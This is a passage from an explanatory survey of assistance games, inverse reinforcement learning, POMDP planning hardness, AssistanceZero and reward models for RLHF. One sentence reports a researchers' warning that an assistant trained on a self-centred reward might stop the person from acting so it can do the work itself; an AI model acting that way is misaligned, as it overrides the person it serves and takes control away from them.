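The person may be a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well by assuming the person's latest choice is their favourite. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. A similar result holds when the person moves between different situations.

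But the observer can't recover the rest of the person's preferences. Suppose someone watches only thrillers from the beginning. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or like all films equally, and either kind of person counts as a no-regret learner. Any guess will be wrong about one of them by an amount that never shrinks, however long the observer watches. This doesn't matter if the assistant only has to suggest another thriller, but it does when no thrillers are available.

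The other possible learner follows the Boltzmann formula using estimated rewards, and these estimates converge on the true rewards. This learner keeps choosing worse options occasionally, so an observer can infer how much worse they are by counting how often the learner chooses each option and working backwards through the formula.

For example, suppose β = 1 and tea is truly better than coffee by 1. Someone who picks at random for the first 100 drinks and then takes tea 73% of the time will have chosen tea for about 62% of the first 200 drinks, which implies a difference of 0.47. After 1,000 drinks, the share is 71% and the implied difference is 0.88. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on this method's total error, and the average error shrinks as long as no option becomes too rare. The limit is looser when β is small or the person seldom chooses some option, and it applies only after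 the person has tried every option at least once. They conjecture that some algorithm can also closely match the learner's final choice probabilities, with the total error growing only as the square root of the number of choices.

The guarantee depends on the person eventually learning what is good for them. The woman who wants salad already knows, but she still eats doughnuts at seven lunches out of ten, and her choices match her preferences no better after 100 lunches than after ten.

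## The assistance game: acting well while unsure what someone wants

Unlike an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, an assistant has to act before it has finished learning, and the person may change her behaviour to help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combined acting and learning in one model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

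### The rules of the game

The two players are a person and a robot. A game consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible preferences, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and the person's actual preference, θ
- a prior over the starting state and θ
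- a discount factor for later rewards

Only the person knows θ, which stays the same throughout. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward. If she wants coffee, the robot has a reason to make it for her but not to drink it itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

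Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that understands this signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At either limit, making one of each and making two of the more valuable item both lead to a total of 51.

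Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. The example proves that a person who acts this way can teach the robot poorly, even when the robot expects that behavior.

### From two players to one planner

The best policy for each player depends on the other's policy, so a planner has to find both at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "open the left cupboard if you want tea and the right one if you want coffee". The person applies the rule to her own preference, and the coordinator learns about θ from her action.

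The coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which only θ is hidden, so the robot needs just the current state and its belief about θ to act optimally, however long the game has lasted.

The drawback is the number of rules. A rule assigns an action to every possible preference, so with |A_H| human actions and |Θ| preferences there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. At every step the coordinator chooses one rule and one of the robot's |A_R| actions, so it has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person and a robot cooking together. At each step, each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes the coordinator has 64 choices, and with ten it has about 4.2 million.

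Malik and colleagues found that the planner can avoid listing the rules by working backwards from the end of the game. By the time it evaluates a robot plan, it has already computed how the robot would respond to anything the person might do. Because the person knows θ, the planner can then work out her best action for each recipe separately. With ten recipes, it compares four actions ten times instead of considering about a million rules. The coordinator then chooses only among the robot's four actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

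They timed exact planning with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Listing every rule | Computing the person's best action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the old method failed to finish in two hours and the new one took five seconds. The new method still took much longer than it did with two ingredients, because the number of robot plans also grows. A plan is an action now and a further plan for each thing the person might do next. If both players have three actions, there are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. The planner discards plans that could never be best, but only after generating them.

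The new method also allows for people who make mistakes. The coordinator's original POMDP assumes that the person always follows the best rule. Malik and colleagues can instead assign probabilities to her actions based on her Q-values, for example with the Boltzmann formula.

In the solutions, the person acts in ways that teach the robot what she wants. Soup needs tomatoes and a sandwich does not, so a person who wants soup adds tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because adding bread or meat could suggest either dish. The robot takes her inaction to mean that she wants a sandwich. In the tests, pairs using this strategy always made the right dish, while a robot that assumed the person was acting as if she were alone failed up to half the time.

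But a real person might do nothing because she is thinking. In simulations with four recipes, the person and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught in this way, even if she made random slips. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not. This is a modelling error, because the robot has the wrong model of how she acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

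### How hard it is to plan with hidden information

Solving a POMDP is hard even with few actions. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, whereas the same problem is in P when the agent can see the state. Hiding the state makes the problem harder because a good plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. If the agent gets no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete.

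Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computing in advance, there is probably no way to store an optimal policy compactly and carry it out quickly. Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general either. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that estimating the best achievable reward to within a fixed error is PSPACE-hard.

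Assistance games are a special case in which θ never changes and everything else is visible, but they are still hard to solve. Alan Fern and colleagues proved in 2014 that helping someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result.

When there are only a few possible preferences, a planner can round its beliefs to a grid and compute a policy for each grid point. The grid grows quickly as the number of preferences increases. With probabilities rounded to steps of 0.1, it has 11 points for two possible preferences, 92,378 for ten, and about 636 million for thirty.

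If the interaction has no fixed end, exact planning is impossible in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy earns at least a given total reward, whether or not future rewards are discounted. If they are not discounted, approximate versions of the problem are undecidable too.

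Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards add little to the total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 steps together add less than 0.01. An assistant can therefore plan 66 steps ahead and ignore the rest, although finding the best 66-step plan may still be infeasible.

Some questions about endless interactions also become decidable if the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) prove this for some goals that the agent must achieve with probability 1. Their algorithm tracks only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. But in one of their examples, with n + 2 states, the agent needs at least 2^n − 1 steps to learn the exact state.

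Planning is even harder if the robot also has private information, such as a camera feed that the person can't see. Each player must then act without knowing what the other has observed. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that planning for two such cooperating agents is NEXP-hard. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

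Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent privately learns one location on a large floor and names a tile for it. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same location or clashing tiles for neighbouring ones. To be sure of avoiding this, both must follow the same valid design for the whole floor. Thirty binary digits can specify a floor a billion tiles wide, so the design can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

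P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even if P = NP. Assistance games avoid this difficulty because θ is the only private information.

### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first fast algorithm that is guaranteed to play an assistance game well. It applies to a game that the players repeat over T rounds.

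There are N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions. The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, though it may change from round to round. In each round:

1. The person sees her current preference and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not her preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it is.

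A policy for the person assigns one of M_H actions to each of N preferences, and a policy for the assistant assigns one of M_A responses to each of the person's actions. This gives M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) joint policies, or 10^20 if M_H, N and M_A are all 10. The benchmark is the joint policy that would have earned the most over all T rounds.

Once the assistant's policy is known, the person's best action for each preference is easy to find. An algorithm therefore needs to search only the assistant's M_A^(M_H) policies (10^10 in this example).

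Suppose a colleague can ring a bell once or twice, and the assistant responds by bringing one of three trays. The first has tea, coffee and cocoa, the second has water, juice and milk, and the third has coffee, cocoa, water and juice. She is equally likely to want any of the six drinks, and the reward is 1 if the tray includes the drink she wants. The assistant needs to choose a tray for one ring and a tray for two.

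Choosing the largest tray first covers four drinks, but either of the others then adds only one, for a total of five. The best choice is the first two trays, which cover all six. A tray adds less when the other tray already includes some of its drinks. A function with this kind of diminishing returns is called submodular.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game of this form is a case of submodular maximisation, for which fast approximate algorithms already exist. They represent the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, one for each human action, that match the action with a response. For any given preference, the set is worth as much as its best pair, because the person can choose the action that leads to it. Adding a pair never lowers the value, and it helps less as the set grows, which is the defining property of submodularity.

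The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the assistant may split each response among several options, such as half of one tray and half of another. It then picks whole options at random, using the fractions as probabilities. Suppose there are k signals, and for each one the fractional solution gives a weight of 1/k to a tray with the right drink. This earns full credit in the easier problem because the weights add up to 1. After random selection, the chance that at least one signal brings the right drink is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 75% for two signals, 65% for ten, and never below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

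A single planner controlling both players can earn at least 63% of the benchmark, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. Its running time is polynomial in N, M_H, M_A and T.

When the person and the assistant are separate players, the person runs this algorithm on the preferences she has had so far and carries out her half of the result. The assistant uses a separate learning routine for each of her actions to find, by trial and error, which response earns the most reward. This works only if the meaning of her actions rarely changes, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues modify her algorithm so that it seldom changes its policy.

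The average shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, she can announce each new policy through a series of actions, and the shortfall shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

These are guarantees for very long games. If each player has ten actions and the unstated constants are set to 1, the first bound on the average shortfall falls below 1 only after about 10^14 rounds, and the second after about three billion. Actual play could be much better than the bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

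The most that any fast algorithm can guarantee is 63% of the best possible reward. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the k sets that together contain the most elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some k sets cover all the elements or no k sets cover much more than 63% of them. The problem becomes an assistance game if each element is a drink, each set is a tray and k is the number of signals. An algorithm that always earned a larger share of the best reward could tell Feige's two cases apart.

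The limit applies even to a single planner that controls both players and knows how probable each preference is. For algorithms that learn over repeated rounds, it holds unless RP equals NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP without ever wrongly answering yes. The possible loss of 37% comes from limited computation, since an exhaustive search would find the best joint policy.

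The game in the proof is hard because the person has too few signals. If she could name any drink without penalty, each name could stand for one preference, and the assistant could look up the best response to each.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that people's preferences do not react to what happens in the game. Suppose there are three drinks and two signals, and the assistant must name the right drink. The best fixed code is right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who chose each preference after studying the earlier rounds could limit the players' success rate to one half, however long they played. Real preferences are not chosen to defeat the players, but the guarantee still does not cover a person whose tastes change in response to the assistant's behaviour.

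The theorem also assumes that the person follows the prescribed algorithm. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but the person has to recalculate a joint policy from her past preferences and act on it even when another action seems more natural. If she doesn't, the theorem gives no guarantee about how the pair will compare with the benchmark.

The assistant also sees the reward after every round, so it can learn good responses without inferring any preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning exists because the reward is usually missing. Finally, each player takes one action per round, and those actions don't affect later situations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions, in which one preference stays fixed, for future work.

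### When planning gets easier

In the hardest POMDPs, the agent gets little or no information about the hidden state. Golowich and colleagues studied POMDPs in which every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about the state, the resulting probability distributions over observations differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. Both differences are measured as the sum of the absolute gaps in probability.

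In the kitchen example, a person opens the left cupboard with probability 0.73 if she wants tea and 0.27 if she wants coffee. Being certain she wants tea differs from being certain she wants coffee by 1 for each drink, or 2 in total. The resulting predictions differ by 0.46 for each cupboard, or 0.92 in total, so γ is 0.92/2 = 0.46.

Golowich and colleagues prove that in an observable POMDP, the agent's starting belief soon stops mattering. If two agents begin with different beliefs and see the same observations, the expected gap between their beliefs shrinks exponentially. The agent can therefore base its decisions on a short stretch of recent history.

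For any fixed γ, this makes approximate planning possible in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n) instead of 2^n. With n = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, that is about 10^30 computation steps instead of 10^301. This is a large improvement in theory, but the method is not yet practical. Suppose a sensor reports the right one of 100 states half the time and a random one otherwise. The bound then guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 143 steps, and even with two available actions, there are about 10^43 action sequences of that length.

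They also proved that their running time was close to the best possible, but the proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI has since refuted. So it is again unknown whether observable POMDPs have a polynomial-time planning algorithm.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, reach a similar running time under a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the kitchen, guessing tea for the left cupboard and coffee for the right gives ρ = 0.73.

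If the guesses are right often enough, at least one recent guess is almost certainly right. Over five mornings in the kitchen, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.27^5, or about 0.1%. The agent could ignore everything before the correct guess if it knew which one that was, but it doesn't, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess and plans with those probabilities.

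Dobson and colleagues prove that every observable POMDP is decodable, but not the reverse. An engineer can compute the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard. Because their condition includes the observable cases, they cite Golowich and colleagues' lower bound, but that bound no longer supports either.

Neither paper is about assistance games, and Dobson and colleagues' theorem requires a reward that the agent can observe, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on a hidden preference. But the theorem's condition suggests when an assistant's planning problem might be manageable. Suppose a person could have any of 1,000 preferences, and the only evidence about hers is which of ten actions she takes. Any rule for guessing her preference will then have at least one preference that it guesses correctly no more than 1% of the time. The exponent in the running time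 grows in proportion to 1/ρ, so it would be at least 73 times as large as in the kitchen.

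## Two approximate assistants: a block-building robot and AssistanceZero

Exact planning in an assistance game quickly becomes infeasible as the game grows, so a working assistant has to simplify. One simplification is to assume that the person acts as if she were alone. In a small building task, a robot that assumes this can leave her unable to get the shape she wants. AssistanceZero, which helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, instead approximates its beliefs and its planning. It can help even when there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

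### What a literal robot cannot learn

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks, starting with the person. She has one of two shapes in mind. The robot puts the second block on top of the first. The tall shape, an L, now needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side.

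A literal robot interprets her actions as standard inverse reinforcement learning does, as if she were building alone. Someone building the low shape alone has to put the next block at the side. Someone building the L alone can add the two blocks in either order, so even a perfectly rational builder puts the next one at the side only half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability for the low shape. If she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives:

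P(low | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2, or one third, so the L is still more probable and the robot completes it by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out the low shape and completes an L by putting its own block at the side. Either way, a person who wants the low shape can't get it. The same happens with any prior b below one third, because 2b/(1 + b) is then less than one half.

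The formula assumes that she never makes a mistake. A lower β would make her action weaker evidence, so 2b/(1 + b) is the highest probability the robot can assign to the low shape after she acts. Her block doubles the odds of that shape from 1:4 to 1:2. Two more pieces of evidence this strong would raise them to 2:1, but she has no more blocks to place.

A ceiling of this kind appears whenever every good action for one goal is also good for another. With more than two goals, the literal robot divides each goal's prior by the number of equally good actions that goal allows, drops the goals that the observed action doesn't serve, and rescales the rest. The first block is an extreme case because both shapes need it, so the robot learns nothing from it about which shape is the goal.

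More computation would not help, because the robot has applied Bayes' rule exactly. If she did act as if she were alone, one third would be the correct probability and the L would be the best guess. The modelling error is assuming she would act this way in front of a robot that is about to finish her building.

### Expecting deliberate signals

A pragmatic robot expects the person to choose actions partly for what they reveal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac construct one in three steps:

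1. Imagine a literal robot that chooses its own actions by the Boltzmann formula, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
2. For each shape, work out which action would be best for a person who knows how that robot responds.
3. Interpret the real person's action as a choice made in this way.

Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. With a prior of 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, it follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time. It follows a top block with a side block 88% of the time. The person's expected rewards are then:

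| Shape she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L does better by building upwards, because that leaves the imagined robot less uncertain. A side block is therefore evidence for the low shape. After a side block, the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape approaches 1 as the person's own β grows, however small the prior was.

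The signal depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot never made any, it would complete an L after either action, and the two actions would be equally good for either kind of person. The signal also depends on the person noticing fairly small differences in reward. In this example, the pragmatic robot's belief reaches 0.71 if her β is 5, but if her β is 1 it reaches only 0.31, below the literal robot's ceiling.

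Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable. In these games, no two goals share a best signalling action, and the players do as well when the human has to signal the goal as they would if the robot already knew it. Checking these two conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

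The conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs at least one human action of its own, so there can't be more goals than actions. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has infinitely many possible preferences and a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send her signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where actions only partly separate the goals, and they tested their method only on simulated versions of the two-shape task.

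### The risk of reading too much into an action

A pragmatic robot does badly with someone who isn't signalling. In the two-shape task with a prior of 0.2, suppose each person chooses perfectly, either as if alone or as a teacher. The pair then complete the right shape this often:

| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

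The literal robot always builds an L, which is what 80% of people want. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who signals. But among people who want an L and act as if they were alone, half put their block at the side, and the robot then builds them the low shape. On average, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal one only if more than half of people signal.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two mismatched pairs of person and robot. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a person who doesn't. The proof assumes that teaching a literal robot never does worse than not teaching it. It also relies on the definition of a literal robot as the best partner for someone who acts as if alone, so replacing it with a pragmatic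 robot can't help that person.

They also used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants knew that another person would learn from watching them. Even with these deliberate teachers, the pragmatic robot identified the reward function slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

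One reason is that not everyone taught the way the model assumed. The literal model described 30% of the teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations, this mix of teachers lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The mix explains only part of the result, so the teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

Milli and Dragan found that a blend of the literal and teaching models predicted the teachers' movements much better, but using it made the pragmatic robot no more accurate. They also constructed an example in which the model that better predicts behaviour is worse at identifying the goals behind it.

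Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control. The two-shape task supports both sides. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, whatever they do. The pragmatic robot fails more people if few of them signal, but anyone who learns the code can get either shape.

### Planning with more than 10^400 goals

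The action-separable method can't scale to Minecraft, where players build with cubes and the possible goals vastly outnumber the possible actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game in which a person builds a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the finished design, but the assistant does not. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The designs are houses that people built in an earlier study.

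Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of how the person acts, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the clearest training signal was to avoid placing any. The rewards were also noisy because they depended on the person's actions too.

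AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four kinds of output, known as heads:

| Head | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action to take | The choices that the search makes |
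| Value | The total reward still to come | The rewards that followed |
| Goal | The block type at each location in the finished house | The real design |
| Human action | What the person will do next | What the simulated person did |

AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next position after each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so the last two heads supply estimates. Each simulation in the search proceeds as follows:

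1. Choose an assistant action, favouring actions that look valuable, that the policy head recommends and that the search has seldom tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before, and use the value head to estimate the rest.
5. Update the estimated value of every assistant action along the way.

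After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Suppose the goal head gives a 70% chance that an empty location should hold stone. Placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant would usually do better to wait for more evidence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that were not used in training. They used a model that imitated human players instead of a real person.

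| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Human actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 71% |
| PPO, basic version | 0% | 203 | 72% |
| PPO, best version | 7% | 191 | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 | 80% |

The best PPO version had extra help in training, including a reward based only on the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

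Once trained, AssistanceZero did equally well without the search, building 27.3% of the house when it used only the policy head. This is a form of amortisation, in which the computationally heavy planning happens during training and the network then produces a good action directly. The network also needed memory, because the assistant infers the goal from what the person has already done. In a smaller test, a version without memory made no useful contribution.

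### What a block-by-block belief loses

A full posterior would need a probability for every possible house. The goal head instead gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in all. These probabilities do not show which blocks go together.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) illustrates the loss with two cells that may each hold a hidden object. In one case exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other either both are or neither is. Each cell has a 50% chance of being occupied in both cases, so separate probabilities for the cells can't distinguish the two cases. A planner that fills each cell independently will spend half its simulations on arrangements that can't occur. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) notes that the error from this kind of simplification grows with the number of variables.

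AssistanceZero avoids much of this problem for two reasons. The rewards in this game add up block by block, so if each block's probability is correct, the expected reward of any fixed set of placements is correct too. The network also recalculates every probability from the whole history after each simulated action, so it can learn that one block is evidence about others. If a roof is equally likely to be all red or all blue, the goal head initially gives every roof block a 50% chance of being red, but once the person places a red one, the head can predict red for the rest.

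The assistant's behaviour suggests that it learned such connections. In one case, it built walls too high, and after the person broke a single block, the assistant removed the others at that height.

Separate probabilities would be a more serious limitation if the reward depended on combinations of blocks. If a roof had value only when all its blocks matched, an assistant would need to represent that red and blue never mix, which the goal head's output at any one moment does not show. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) can represent such links because its network predicts hidden items one at a time, taking earlier predictions into account. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, the method achieved 55% to 91% of the benefit of exact search with 4.6 to 35.8 times less computing.

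### Which model of the person to train with

An assistant learns to help whatever simulated person it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. In half the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant.

Two of the models only maximise reward. One uses PPO with some added randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann formula, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three models imitate the recordings, and three combine imitation with a search for reward. The table includes the best predictor of each combined type, and its scores are for people building alone. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did.

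| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people's actions worst and built faster than people did. Assistants trained with them also did worst when paired with the other models. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people did. Imitation with search predicted actions slightly less well, but it matched people's overall speed and produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the study with real players.

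These models can also avoid choosing between literal and pragmatic interpretation. If people behave differently with a helper, the recordings can show how, and the assistant can learn to respond without a theory of signalling. But five people are a small sample, and they may not signal the way other players do.

### The study with real players

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a fine-tuned assistant and with an experienced human player, in random order. They did not know which assistant they had.

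On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections.

The fine-tuned assistant's training copied the early stages of language model training. The assistant first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, and then to imitate the expert assistant from recordings. Only nine sessions included that expert, so it had few examples to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because single moves such as a step to the left are hard for people to judge. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero can help real people, but not that assistance games work better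 than the full training language models receive.

### What Minecraft shows about worst-case hardness

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of optimal play in any game, so its success does not contradict the worst-case hardness theorems about assistance games and POMDPs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite it as an algorithm that performs well in tests, but they describe provably optimal play as a problem it left open.

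The task is also easier than the figure of 10^400 makes it sound. That figure includes every arrangement of blocks that could serve as a goal, but the training and test houses come from the same collection, and people built all of them. Real houses have continuous walls and repeated materials, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It can sometimes help with almost no knowledge of the design, for example by digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline. It also gets a reward for every block, and it can remove a block it placed by mistake.

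A designer could remove these advantages without adding goals. Suppose the walls of each house encode a logic formula, and the roof is red if the formula has a solution and blue otherwise. Predicting the roof colour from the walls would require determining whether the formula has a solution, and the Minecraft results provide no evidence that the network could do this reliably.

Nobody can compute the best possible assistant's score, so we also don't know how close AssistanceZero came to it. The human expert's higher rating shows that AssistanceZero could be improved, but not how much of the gap comes from computational error, which better planning would remove, and how much comes from modelling error in the simulated players.

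### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

Later systems apply assistance games to conversation, but with simpler planning. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that people revise their goals as they talk. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later ask for the cake to be dairy-free. Their system uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. They describe exact inference in this setting as intractable and do not claim that their approximation is optimal.

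Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that AssistanceZero and earlier solvers can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their assistant keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user wants and looks only one exchange ahead. It asks a question if the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's effort. In simulated cooking tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Tracking each preference separately, much as AssistanceZero tracks each block, helped substantially.

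*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model system with human participants. In the construction task, the person and the robot each had private information about the goal. The system used language models to infer what the partner wanted and to plan, and conventional software to check that each action was physically possible. Participants finished in fewer steps with this system, and trusted it more, than with a policy trained on many goals through reinforcement learning.

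An assistant can also avoid inferring the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop. Their method takes code that people have written and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a total probability above a threshold. If each piece of text has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to write six pieces, because a seventh would lower the total to 0.48. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. When the assistant stops at a decision, the programmer still has to make it.

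## Reward models: one score for many people and purposes

AssistanceZero estimates what one player wants and updates that estimate after every block. Chatbots have mostly learned from reward models, which are simpler. A reward model is a neural network that gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking. Modelling errors can make that score reflect how many people prefer a response but not how strongly, or reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal.

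### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works like this:

1. Judges see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

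To predict the choices, the developer assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of response a, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and β = 1, so a gap of 1 between two scores predicts that judges pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Training minimises a loss, added up over all the comparisons:

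loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

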